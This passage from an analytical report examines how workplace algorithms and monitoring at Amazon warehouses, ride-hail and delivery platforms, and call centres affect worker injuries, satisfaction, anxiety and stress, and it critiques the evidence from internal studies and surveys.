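Amazon started Project Soteria to explain why injuries at its fulfilment centres had fallen in 2020. The centres averaged 7.2 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year in the first eleven weeks of 2020, and 5.4 in the next 29 weeks, during the pandemic. The project's history comes mainly from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), the majority staff report that also described Amazon's speed targets, and from the internal documents in the committee's *Appendix C*. The committee's majority is openly hostile to Amazon, and the company gave it only some of the papers, so the documents are better evidence than the committee's commentary.

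Amazon had changed many things at once, which made it hard for the Soteria team to separate the effects of each policy. In March the company stopped monitoring rates, paused disciplinary write-ups for slow work, raised pay by $2 an hour and let workers take unlimited unpaid time off. In April first-aid staff began visiting workers at their stations. Lower stock levels also left the storage bins less full, which makes picking easier. The team had data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks, and used 42 variables to estimate the effect of each policy. It reweighted the data so that the workers it compared were similar in the characteristics it had measured, but other differences between them could still have affected the results.

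The team concluded that unlimited unpaid time off, the pause in discipline, and the visiting first-aid staff had done most to reduce injuries. It suspected that the first-aid staff had also made workers less likely to report discomfort. Part of the record low may therefore have been due to workers reporting less.

The team attributed the effects of the other two policies to autonomy. Workers who could stay home when sore, and slow down without a write-up, had more control over their work and got hurt less. If that is right, autonomy and health improved together, and employers could have reduced injuries by giving workers more control.

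Project Soteria also found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work, and more than doubled after a second. The team blamed stress and fear of dismissal, but the pain could also come before the write-up. A picker whose shoulder has begun to hurt might slow down, get written up, and report the injury a week later.

For an average full-time employee, each extra 15 hours of flexible time was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury. The team also warned that cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25%, but the first estimate, if it compounds, implies a rise of only about 16% (0.85^(−14/15) ≈ 1.16). Workers who use up their time off may also be in worse health to begin with, a problem acknowledged in a later Amazon paper on the project.

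Leaders refused to keep either policy but temporarily accepted a smaller change that the team had suggested. Amazon's system automatically sends write-ups to the slowest workers in jobs with numerical targets. When the company resumed disciplining workers for being slow in October 2020, it lowered the share who received write-ups from 5% to 3%. By September 2024, the share was back at 5%.

### The same injuries at a faster pace

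After that refusal, leaders asked the Soteria team for ways to reduce injuries that wouldn't slow the work. The team's August 2020 paper poses a new mathematical problem:

maximise **rate × hours × headcount**, subject to **predicted injury likelihood ≤ a chosen limit**

Productivity is the objective here, and injury is a constraint. The program could adjust eight things, including the pick rate, hours, unpaid time off, staffing and the frequency of write-ups.

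For pickers at robotic sites, the "optimized" rate was 341 items an hour, up 21% from 282, with no increase in injuries. To reach it, Amazon would have had to increase unpaid time off by more than 600%, raise staffing by 26% to its full level, and issue far more write-ups. The increase in write-ups is odd, since the same paper links write-ups to injuries.

If more time off prevents injuries, a program that minimises injuries keeps them at the lower level. A program that maximises output under an injury limit instead raises the pace of work until injuries are back at the limit. Workers then get the extra time off, but they have to work faster and have no fewer injuries.

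The 341 figure is also doubtful as a prediction, because the model used daily averages for whole sites in the first half of 2020 and had to predict the effects of changes as extreme as a sevenfold increase in unpaid time off. For packers, it recommended 147 items an hour instead of 65. The team said this rate wasn't feasible for several kinds of packing, and attributed the problem to data that treated all packers as if they did the same job. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted either rate.

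### Rotating the pickers

In spring 2021, a warehouse in Washington state tried job rotation, in which pickers spent at most about three quarters of a shift picking and then moved to other work. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, tendons or nerves) fell by 50% compared with the first 13 weeks of the year.

This decrease at one site is weak evidence, although Amazon's analysts called it statistically significant. In their own table, five robotic sites outside the pilot had decreases at least as large over the same weeks, and six had increases of 123% or more.

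The pilot's effect on speed is also unclear. The average pick rate dropped from 300 items an hour in early March to about 260 in early June. Fuller bins and an influx of new pickers explain some of that drop, so rotation may have slowed picking by less than 40 items an hour.

The Senate HELP Committee writes that workers' rates then rose above their starting level, but the weekly figures in its appendix show pickers still averaging 264 in early July. The rise applies only to the most experienced pickers, and only after a correction for how full the bins were, which takes their rate from 307 to about 330. Even this rise may be an artefact, because the analysts changed the correction formula in the same week that they chose as the starting point. A week earlier, the corrected rate under the old formula was 338, although these pickers' actual rate was 302 in both weeks.

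Another Amazon team pointed out that rotation spreads a dangerous task over more people without making the task safer. Some workers rotate into jobs that are worse for them. An employer would therefore need to track injuries among everyone who rotates, including packers who take a turn at picking.

### A limit of 1,940 movements

Project Elderwand, run by Amazon's ergonomists, took the more direct approach of limiting how many items a person picks. The team used computer models of the body to estimate how much compression the lower back accumulates over a shift. The total passed the recommended level at between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in ten hours, depending on posture and on whether people used the station's ladder. The team set its limit at 1,940, the most lenient end of the range, which is about 216 picks an hour excluding breaks. In August 2021, pickers at robotic sites averaged 2,398 a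 shift, and some picked more than 3,000.

The ergonomists claimed that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, and the committee repeats this figure. But 19.1% is just the reduction in picks, from 2,398 to 1,940. According to the same document, each extra 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would make the benefit only 3% to 4%. Even those percentages describe modelled load on the back, which may not be proportional to injury. Some limit seems reasonable given the mechanics of the back, but the size of its benefit was unknown.

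 Only a trial could measure it, and the team designed one.

Elderwand is a rare example of a managing system with a health limit built in. The software would compare each picker's speed with a limit of 216 picks an hour. After half an hour, it would offer an optional break to anyone working faster than that. At the end of the hour, it would stop assigning them work until their average fell to 216. A picker working at the average speed of 266 picks an hour would rest for about 11 minutes in every hour. Amazon already used 30-second pauses, but these hadn't reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries. Because the designers expected that some people might race to earn longer breaks, the fastest pickers would get compulsory breaks every 15 minutes. The limit would protect pickers' backs but somewhat reduce their autonomy, since they couldn't decline the break at the end of the hour.

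The team planned to apply the limit at 25 randomly chosen sites for four months and compare their injuries with those at similar sites. It would also have tracked job satisfaction, absence and resignations, so the trial could have shown whether the measures diverged. A test at a single site came first, to check for disruption to operations, and was too small to detect a change in injuries. Amazon told the committee that the software failed to enforce the limit and that the company chose other ways to reduce strain. Amazon never imposed the limit, and the larger trial seems not to have gone ahead.

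### Do faster workers get hurt less?

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a picker. Amazon's head of workplace health and safety had already asked Core AI, another internal group made up of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit the project. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour were injured at little more than half the rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers have a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury", which it called frailty, and that these workers also tend to be slower.

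Core AI's finding doesn't show that speed is harmless. Suppose a sturdy worker has a 1.6% yearly risk of injury at 200 items an hour and 2% at 250, while a frail worker has a 4% risk at 100 and 5% at 150. If the sturdy worker does 250 and the frail one 100, the faster worker has half the risk. Yet an extra 50 items an hour would raise either person's risk by a quarter. An employer who sets the pace needs to know how the same person's risk changes when they speed up, and can't learn that by comparing different people.

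Injuries can also slow workers down. One worker told the committee that he picked 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder and could manage only 55 afterwards. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so it couldn't tell whether being slow had led to people's injuries or resulted from them. Workers who leave after an injury also skew the comparison, because those who keep working at high speeds are the ones who can tolerate them. Core AI also lacked data on the rates Amazon expected of workers, and it conceded that high targets might make people rush and get hurt.

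Comparing months instead of people gives the opposite result. Another Amazon team used 64 monthly figures, starting in January 2017, and found a correlation of 0.76 between a productivity measure and recordable injuries at robotic sites. The correlation was weak or absent at the other kinds of site. This is consistent with robots setting a harmful pace, but other things also change from month to month. In November 2018, robotic sites were less productive than in January but had a higher injury rate (11.5 compared with 8.1). Inexperienced seasonal staff could explain both differences. An Amazon witness similarly objected that the team should have accounted for how long workers had been in the job.

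Amazon followed Core AI's advice and dropped the pilot of slower containers. It tested more frequent safety meetings for new staff instead, and concluded that these reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

In its public reply to the committee, Amazon calls Soteria analytically unsound and says it never used the paper. It also says a Washington state judge considered the paper before ruling that the evidence didn't support claims that Amazon's pace of work is hazardous. In a blog post, Amazon complained that the committee's report contained "selective, outdated information," according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*.

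The ruling counts strongly in Amazon's favour, although failing to prove a hazard doesn't show that the work was safe. The claim that Amazon never used Soteria is harder to accept, because the company adopted the 3% threshold after the team proposed it. The August 2020 paper also records approval for another of the team's proposals, to let workers earn unpaid time off gradually. Core AI's criticisms came two years after leaders rejected the first recommendations, so they can't explain that decision.

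The committee and Amazon also disagree about the overall injury rate. The committee calculates that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. Amazon points to its courier and delivery operations, where the injury rate was 6.3, compared with an industry average of 9.7. Both can be correct because the figures cover different workplaces, but neither separates the effect of work pace from other causes.

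The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Amazon's pace causes injuries. The rise in minor injuries at busy robotic sites, the fall in injuries when Amazon relaxed its rules, and the ergonomic models all support this link, and Core AI's comparison is too weak to outweigh them. A trial that randomly assigned different target rates would provide much better evidence.

### The games workers play

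Injury records don't measure how much control workers have. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, observing their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. They found gaps between the work the tracking system recorded and the work people actually did, which someone had to sort out by hand. Workers also had what they called "tricks" for dealing with the system and its rates.

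Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks as work games, an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. In the factory where Burawoy worked, machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. Winning relieved the boredom and felt good, but it also produced more for the company. Workers took part willingly, and neither pay nor coercion fully explained their effort. Cheon and Erickson likewise describe forms of resistance at Amazon that are also partly consent.

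Games like these make both satisfaction and autonomy harder to measure. A picker who enjoys beating the rate may report a better day and a sense of control, even though the company still sets the rate and the extra movements add to the load on the picker's back. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this is. Employers still have reason to ask what happens to workers who stop playing, because a picker who can slow down without being written up has a kind of control that a trick for beating the rate doesn't provide.

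## Gig work, where satisfied drivers are also more anxious

Ride-hail drivers in London were more satisfied than other workers, but also clearly more anxious. Their anxiety is surprising if control over work protects wellbeing, because a driver can switch off the app and go home, while an Amazon picker who slows down risks a write-up.

### What London's Uber drivers reported

The best evidence comes from *Uber Happy* (2018), by Berger, Frey and colleagues. In March 2018 the polling company ORB telephoned 1,001 Uber drivers in London and asked them the four wellbeing questions that Britain's statistics office uses in its surveys, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the drivers with 5,715 employees and 1,523 self-employed people in London who answered the official survey in 2016 and 2017.

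| Average answer, 0–10 | Uber drivers | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life nowadays | 7.89 | 7.62 | 7.65 |
| Feel that what they do is worthwhile | 7.97 | 7.80 | 7.91 |
| Happy yesterday | 7.58 | 7.51 | 7.60 |
| Anxious yesterday | 3.98 | 3.05 | 2.99 |

Drivers scored 0.27 points higher than employees on life satisfaction and 0.93 points higher on anxiety. Measured in standard deviations of employees' answers, the anxiety gap (0.35) is about twice the satisfaction gap (0.18). An employer might copy Uber's arrangements if it cared only about life satisfaction, but would avoid them if it cared only about anxiety.

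Differences in background don't explain the gaps with employees. Most of the drivers were immigrants, nearly all were men, and they typically earned less than other Londoners, but adjusting for such differences widened the gaps to 0.37 points for satisfaction and 1.21 for anxiety. London's traffic doesn't explain the anxiety either, because road transport drivers in general averaged 3.05 for anxiety, the same as employees. Freelancers, whose working arrangements are more like those of Uber drivers, averaged 3.49. Berger and colleagues suggest that having more autonomy at work raises both satisfaction and anxiety. They also mention that year's public dispute over Uber's future in the city as a possible cause.

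Uber had a stake in the results. Two of the four authors, Levin and Danda, worked for the company, which also commissioned the survey and supplied the drivers' phone numbers. Uber's agreement with the two academics, Berger and Frey, allowed the company to check how the paper presented confidential information but not to influence the findings, and ORB gave the raw interviews only to the academics. These safeguards seem reasonable, and a paper meant to flatter Uber would be unlikely to have highlighted the drivers' anxiety. Some drivers may still have wondered whether a pollster who had their number would pass their answers to the company.

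People also tend to give more positive answers by telephone than face to face, and the official survey uses both methods. This tendency could account for part of the satisfaction gap. But it would also make the drivers look less anxious than they were, so the anxiety gap is more reliable.

The averages combine two groups of drivers. About four in five wanted to remain independent contractors, while the rest would have preferred to be employees or workers with a guaranteed minimum wage and holiday pay, even if that meant less flexibility. This minority averaged 7.34 for life satisfaction, close to the 7.42 of road transport drivers in general. The average for all the drivers surveyed implies that the majority averaged about 8.0. Among drivers with similar incomes, hours and backgrounds, those who wanted to remain contractors were also 1.09 points less anxious.

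In the same analysis, drivers who preferred flexible hours to fixed ones were 0.81 points *more* anxious. Preferring flexible hours sounds similar to wanting to remain a contractor, but the two preferences may belong to different people. Drivers who want to remain contractors may be content with Uber's terms, while those who need flexible hours may have other demands on their time, such as a second job or a relative to look after.

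Later research neither confirms the London pattern nor clearly contradicts it. In *I work hard for the algorithm*, Duggan, Gruda and Ojo analysed 6,505 reviews that American drivers posted on the job site Glassdoor between 2015 and 2020. About 59% worked for gig platforms such as Uber and DoorDash, and the rest for companies such as UPS and Domino's. They counted words that suggest psychological strain, such as "tense" and "pressure". Gig drivers used slightly fewer of these words than other drivers (a correlation of −0.05) and gave their companies slightly lower ratings (−0.09), both the opposite of the London results. But "no pressure" can be counted as a sign of strain, and people can be satisfied with their lives while disliking a company.

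Duggan and colleagues' main finding is that gig drivers who rated their pay more highly used more strain words, while other drivers showed no such link. They explain this by arguing that gig drivers can earn well only by chasing the app's bonuses and peak prices. However, the analysis compares drivers who gave their company the same overall rating, and that choice may have produced the result. If two drivers both give Uber three stars but one is much happier with the pay, that driver probably dislikes something else more, and it could well be the stress. Without this adjustment, pay ratings and strain words were almost unrelated across all the drivers (−0.02).

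### Why anxious drivers can be satisfied

Drivers may be satisfied because people who value flexibility choose this work. Of the London drivers, 93% agreed that they had joined Uber for a more flexible schedule. The typical driver who preferred flexible hours would have wanted 25% more pay to accept fixed ones. Drivers who would rather be employees were less satisfied, which also fits this explanation. If selection is the main reason, an employer can't expect the same satisfaction from imposing Uber's arrangements on people who never chose them.

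The idea that drivers are satisfied because people who like flexible hours choose the work is less convincing where workers have few alternatives. Only 2% of the London drivers had been unemployed before joining, compared with a quarter in an earlier French study that Berger and colleagues cite. *Postcapitalist precarious work and those in the ‘drivers’’ seat*, which draws on 31 Uber drivers in Toronto, places the unemployed in a separate group from people who drive part-time for extra money. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates, and they report that many workers took up gig work because they had few other options. One electrician joined a platform after failing to find work by handing out visiting cards, and he can now support his family and pay off his debt.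 He might well report high satisfaction without caring much about flexible hours, though interviews with 16 workers can't show how common his situation is.

Unhappy drivers also quit, and ORB called only people who had driven in the previous four weeks and in at least eight weeks of the past year. If departures explained much of the high satisfaction, long-serving drivers should be more satisfied than new ones. Berger and colleagues found no link between satisfaction and time on the platform, although drivers might become less satisfied the longer they work, which would hide the effect.

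Satisfaction also depends on what people compare their job with. Drivers who said their income had risen a lot since joining Uber were about 1.0 point more satisfied with life than those whose income had stayed the same, while those whose income had fallen a lot were 1.7 points less satisfied. Yet the drivers with large rises and those with large falls received almost the same from Uber, £16.49 and £16.15 an hour before the costs of running a car. The 2.7-point difference between them is about ten times the gap between Uber drivers and employees. Their previous jobs are a more likely explanation than anything in the app, though contented drivers may also remember the change in their income as better than it was.

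These figures show that people judge a job against their past, which isn't quite the same as lowering their expectations the longer they stay. *Neoliberal Policies and Rhetoric in the Struggle* (Abernethy, 2025), which draws on interviews with current and former Uber drivers and couriers in Ontario, comes closer to the second idea when it discusses the view of gig work as the "least worst option". Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a preference shaped by poor options. But using satisfaction as a target has a practical problem, because an employer can raise its scores by recruiting people from worse jobs.

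Frequent small choices may also make drivers feel in control. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at Wharton, gives this explanation in *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (2024), based on seven years of research on ride-hailing. A "good bad job" is Cameron's term for work that is attractive and meaningful in ways that mask its structural problems. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, Cameron says a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but will interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions require a decision, such as whether to accept a ride, move to a busier area or go offline. Some drivers follow every suggestion in the hope of earning more, while others decline several rides in a row to try to push up the price. Both groups feel they have a choice and tend to stay online, which is what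 the company wants.

This resembles the games that warehouse workers play with their pick rates, and *“Making Out” While Driving* (2016), an earlier study of ride-hailing, also credits games with keeping drivers engaged. This plausibly explains why drivers enjoy the work, but interviews and observation can't show how much of a score of 7.89 comes from small choices. A platform could find out by offering more of these choices to a random half of its drivers while keeping pay and hours the same for everyone.

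The London data suggest that drivers have real control over when they work. More than a third changed their hours by an average of at least 50% from one week to the next, and their hourly pay barely varied when they did. But drivers have no say over the fare formula or which rides the app offers. A survey that asks about "flexibility" in a single question will mix up control over hours with control over fares and rides.

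Drivers can also lose control over their hours. 刘, 张 and 周 (2026) report in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* that ride-hail drivers in the Chinese cities they studied commonly keep working to protect their account's standing with the platform. Drivers may stop at any time, but the app doesn't show them that stopping hurts this standing.

Selection, comparison with past jobs and small choices can all explain drivers' satisfaction, but none of them obviously explains their anxiety, and its cause remains unclear. Unpredictable income is the most obvious explanation, but in London changes in income had no consistent link with anxiety, although they were closely linked to satisfaction.

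### Separate routes to satisfaction and exhaustion

Research on couriers gives a better idea of how the same software could affect two measures differently. Zhang, Ling and Yang (2026), in *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being*, surveyed 435 couriers in Chongqing who deliver for Meituan and Ele.me, China's two largest food delivery platforms. The couriers first rated how much algorithms control their work, for example by assigning tasks. A month later they rated their time pressure, their workload, the quality of the app's feedback and the clarity of their role. After another month they rated their job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion. All the scales ran from 1 to 5.

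Couriers who reported more algorithmic control also reported more time pressure and a heavier workload, both of which were linked to lower satisfaction and more exhaustion. But they also reported better feedback and a clearer role, which were linked to higher satisfaction and less exhaustion. The table shows how many points each outcome is expected to change when algorithmic control is one point higher.

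| Route | Job satisfaction | Emotional exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Better feedback | +0.114 | −0.047 |
| Clearer role | +0.056 | −0.032 |
| More time pressure | −0.038 | +0.046 |
| Heavier workload | −0.034 | +0.038 |
| All four added together | +0.098 | +0.005 |

Tighter control gives couriers useful feedback but also puts them under more time pressure. These effects cancel out almost exactly for exhaustion, but not for satisfaction, mainly because feedback matters much more to satisfaction. A platform that tracked only job satisfaction would conclude that tighter control was good for couriers, while one that tracked only exhaustion would conclude that it made no difference. Both would miss the extra time pressure, which they could reduce by allowing longer delivery times while keeping the useful feedback.

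The totals are small, and they leave out any effect that control has by other routes. They may not reflect cause and effect, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Spreading the questions over two months makes it less likely that one bad day affected all of a courier's answers. But the researchers measured each thing only once, so they can't show that anyone's exhaustion changed. A courier who was already exhausted might find the same app more controlling. More than a third of the 687 couriers who agreed to take part are missing from the final sample, and the most exhausted may have been the most likely to drop out. Station managers helped recruit the couriers, which could have discouraged complaints.

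Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, found a different split, between wellbeing and performance. They surveyed 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and logistics. Workers who reported supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, tended to see their relationship with the platform as one of mutual support, and those who did tended to have better performance and wellbeing. The indirect effect of supportive practices on performance, through this sense of mutual support, varied with how tightly algorithms controlled the work. It was 0.088 in the least controlled quarter of workers, 0.041 in the middle half and 0.092 in the most controlled quarter. The indirect effect on wellbeing was a little over 0.09 in all three groups. The 18-question wellbeing scale combines feelings and overall judgements, so these results don't show whether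 satisfaction and exhaustion diverge.

Arunkumar and colleagues used double machine learning, in which models first predict workers' answers from background facts such as age, experience and platform. The researchers then look for a relationship in what the models failed to predict, without assuming that the relationship is a straight line. This method gave an indirect effect on wellbeing of +0.094, while an ordinary regression on the same data gave −0.052. The researchers attribute the difference to the ordinary method, and their simulations show that it fails badly when the true relationship is curved. Still, a finding that changes sign with the method deserves some caution, and neither method can correct for unmeasured differences between workers, such as temperament. The researchers also attribute the recovery in performance under heavy control to clear rules, but their survey measured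 how intense the control was, not how clear.

These surveys can't show how changing the app would affect a particular courier. Couriers under tighter control may be more exhausted because they work in the busiest districts. A platform could test the effect of longer deadlines by giving them to a random group of couriers and measuring everyone's satisfaction and exhaustion before and after.

### Platforms that force drivers to stop

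Drivers' physical health is even harder to survey than their anxiety. Novara Media's *‘I Feel Like an Uber Slave’* (2025), a report on a British union's survey of its members, explains that private-hire drivers feel a stigma about poor health and must keep proving to licensing authorities that they are fit to work. This gives them a reason to hide illness, but drivers with health complaints may also be the most eager to answer a union's survey.

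Platforms can easily detect long hours, and some now log workers off when they have worked too long. This is the clearest conflict between health and autonomy in gig work, because the rule protects workers by overriding their decision to continue.

Since January 2018, Uber drivers in Britain have had to stay off the app for six hours after ten hours of work, according to Berger and colleagues. As they describe it, the rule still allows 18 hours of driving in 24 (ten hours of driving, six off, then eight more of driving). It would seldom affect the typical London driver in their sample, who spent about 30 hours a week on the app. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that some Indian platforms also log drivers off after a set number of hours.

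The Chinese rules affect far more people. Caixin's *China’s Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders* (2024) reports that a 55-year-old rider collapsed and died in Hangzhou in September 2024, and that new limits at Meituan and Ele.me followed the public outcry. Ele.me had already introduced some rest measures that August. TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024) describes Meituan's pilot, in which the app first prompted riders to rest. If they kept working past a further limit, it let them finish their current delivery and then blocked new orders until the next day.

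Meituan extended the rule nationwide in December 2024, with a reminder after 8 hours and a forced log-off after 12, according to *为停不下来的骑手按下“暂停键”* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang newspaper 浙江法治报. The clock runs only while a rider has an order, so someone who often waits for work can be out for much longer than 12 hours.

Meituan says the rule logs off 0.54% of the riders at work on an average day. The average rider spends five to six hours a day on deliveries, but a few reach the limit repeatedly. One of them, Wan Denghui, told the newspaper that Meituan had logged him off more than 200 times, or roughly two days in every five since the rule began. He said he worked these hours because of financial pressure, and he now thinks he pushed his body too hard.

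Riders disagree about the rule. Xu Pengfei, who runs a Meituan delivery station in Beijing, told the newspaper 浙江法治报 that many riders ask him to lift the limit in busy periods, when they can earn the most. Xu can only urge them to rest. A courier interviewed in *Chinese Takeout Sites Meituan, Ele.me Step Up Efforts to Prevent Delivery Rider* (Lu, 2024) thought compulsory breaks could prevent accidents but might also cut incomes. Riders in Nanjing were more positive. *平台防疲劳机制“上线” 外卖骑手收入与工作强度如何平衡* (2024), an article in the newspaper 现代快报, reports that once the people with the longest hours had to stop, the others found orders easier to get. One rider who occasionally received the reminder just closed it, so a reminder preserves riders' choice but may do little for their health.

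The log-off may not reduce autonomy overall, because the platform's own rewards encourage long hours. Platforms typically pay more per order once a rider passes a certain volume. Zhou Yunchuan, a senior Meituan rider, said that hard-working riders get higher priority for good orders, so many start early and stay out late to keep their position. Before the rule, a Beijing rider told The Irish Times (2024) that keeping a middling-to-senior rank took more than 12 hours a day. The rider never took a day off, because rest meant earning nothing. The pressure seems to have grown. In surveys by a researcher named Sun, reported by Sixth Tone, the share of full-time riders working over ten hours a day rose from 36.5% in 2018 to 62.6% in 2021.

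Under these rewards, a rider who goes home after ten hours falls behind riders who keep working. A limit for everyone reduces that disadvantage. Riders like Wan lose income and a choice they wanted to make, but riders who would rather stop earlier may gain some control. The 12-hour limit would help this second group more if it were lower, because riders can still compete by working longer, up to 12 hours.

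A limit on hours also still rewards riders for delivering more orders, so they may ride faster, which may be no safer than riding tired. Zhou has delivered as many as 143 orders in a day, or one about every five minutes if he did it within 12 hours. TechNode cites a survey in which more than a third of 1,209 riders had been in an accident. The share of riders logged off measures how often the rule takes effect, not whether it prevents accidents. To judge the rule's effect on health, Meituan would need to compare accidents per rider before and after it took effect, ideally against the same figures from cities that adopted it later.

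Riders can also switch to another app. The man in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Death of delivery rider highlights concerns over working conditions in gig economy*, which appears to describe the Hangzhou case, took orders from several platforms, including Meituan and Ele.me, so separate limits on each might not have stopped him. In London, fewer than 3% of the Uber drivers surveyed in 2018 used another ride-hailing app, so few would have had one ready when Uber's limit took effect, but that figure may well be out of date. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many riders in either country keep working on another app after a log-off. A limit across all apps would require platforms to pool their records of each person's hours, and riders would have to accept more monitoring in exchange for more reliable rest.

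## Call centres, where software scores both the call and the worker's mood

Call-centre software can record everything agents say and how they say it, while a delivery platform that limits riders' hours needs to know only when they are working. In the late 1990s, software already routed calls and set the pace, but supervisors judged the quality of calls, usually by listening to a small sample. Software now does much of the judging, and some products also estimate how stressed the agent is.

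### How software scores a call

The software transcribes each call and checks the text against a list of things the agent should have done, such as confirming the caller's identity or reading out a legal warning. Sentiment analysis, which estimates from words or tone of voice whether a speaker is pleased or angry, adds further scores. Some products do this during the call and show the agent prompts, such as to slow down or show more sympathy. The scores appear on dashboards where managers can rate and rank agents, a practice Christl examined in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (2023). At Co-op Legal Services in Britain, a system that uses OpenAI's technology grades staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026).

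For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres in November 2025. They found that 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording. Such recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but not always, so the share of agents whose sentiment is scored is probably lower. Union representatives from eight call centres told the researchers that sentiment scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For an agent who normally earns a bonus of £300 a month, that would be up to £120.

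Some agents have seen their scores drop without explanation since the software arrived. Managers and suppliers typically say that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the union representatives suspect that it also reacts to tone and may penalise certain accents or neurodiverse workers. Representatives probably hear most from agents with a grievance, so these interviews can't establish how common the problem is. But agents can't rule it out, because they can't see the scoring criteria.

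Employers' main argument for the software is that it scores every call instead of a sample. Suppose an agent's call scores vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 15 points. A supervisor who listens to five calls will typically be off by about 7 points (15/√5), while software that scores 400 calls will be off by less than one. Scoring more calls is therefore fairer, but it reduces only sampling error. If errors in recognising an agent's accent lower each score by 4 points, the agent's average will be 4 points too low however many calls the software scores. Supervisors have prejudices too, but an agent can dispute a score with a supervisor.

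In some call centres agents can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but in others this is hard to arrange, and many managers barely understand how the scores work. Pannini and Benassi found that agents felt less negative about the tools where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026), based on interviews with 34 call-centre workers, also suggests that the organisation matters. The workers tended to "see through" the technology and understand their experience in terms of the company's structure, relationships at work and the wider economy. Workers could therefore dread scoring software at one employer and tolerate the same software at another.

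A tone score measures the mood an agent displays, which may differ from what the agent feels. Researchers call the effort of displaying the required feelings emotional labour. An agent who forces a cheerful voice through ten angry calls may score well and go home exhausted. A system that aims for a friendly tone could therefore raise both the tone score and the agent's stress.

### What monitoring does to satisfaction, stress and performance

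Two meta-analyses have pooled the research on electronic monitoring, much of which took place in call centres. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples, many of them probably also in the first analysis. The table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

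| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |

Both analyses link monitoring to more stress but show no clear effect on overall performance. They differ somewhat on satisfaction, but the intervals overlap, so a small negative effect would fit both. If Ravid and colleagues' figures are right, an employer who tracked only satisfaction would conclude that monitoring was harmless.

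These correlations are small, but the differences they describe can affect a fair number of people. Suppose half the workforce is monitored and stress follows a bell curve. A correlation of 0.11 then means that monitored workers are on average 0.22 standard deviations more stressed than the others. If 20 in every 100 unmonitored workers are stressed enough to worry their employer, about 27 in every 100 monitored workers will be. By the same arithmetic, if 20 in every 100 unmonitored workers are dissatisfied, about 26 in every 100 monitored workers will be. A correlation of −0.01 for performance means the two groups perform almost equally well.

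The effect on stress is probably larger in real jobs. When Siegel and colleagues separated the studies by setting, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories, where participants might spend a few minutes on a task that doesn't matter to them. A correlation of 0.16 would raise the number of stressed workers from 20 in every 100 to 30. The correlation with performance in workplaces was 0.04, still too small to distinguish from zero. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to behave in ways that harm the employer, such as working less than they could (a correlation of 0.09).

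How the employer uses the data also seems to matter. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.25 with performance targets and −0.08 without them. Where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, satisfaction was also lower (−0.31) and stress was higher (0.27). Chongqing's couriers, by contrast, were more satisfied when they rated the app's feedback highly. The results may differ because the courier survey asked how good the feedback was, while the meta-analysis recorded only whether workers received any, and in many monitored jobs feedback means being told you have missed a target.

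Ravid and colleagues conclude that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics, but their figures are less definite. For monitoring meant to keep records or protect safety, the interval for stress runs from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero, so such monitoring may have no effect on stress. No study in their analysis measured stress under monitoring meant purely to help workers develop, the kind an employer would most want to know about.

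Their 2020 analysis found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and performance of assigned tasks, but a later and larger version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Individual studies vary, and *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call-centre workers whose supervisors assessed them more often handled calls better. The benefit may come from how supervisors use the recordings, in which case an automatic score that no one discusses with the worker would help less.

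Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could score the sentiment of every call. Today's systems monitor more and link the results to pay more often, so the old averages may understate how much these systems affect stress. But monitoring may also be less stressful now that workers expect it. Finding out would require studies of the current software.

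### Happiness and sales at British Telecom

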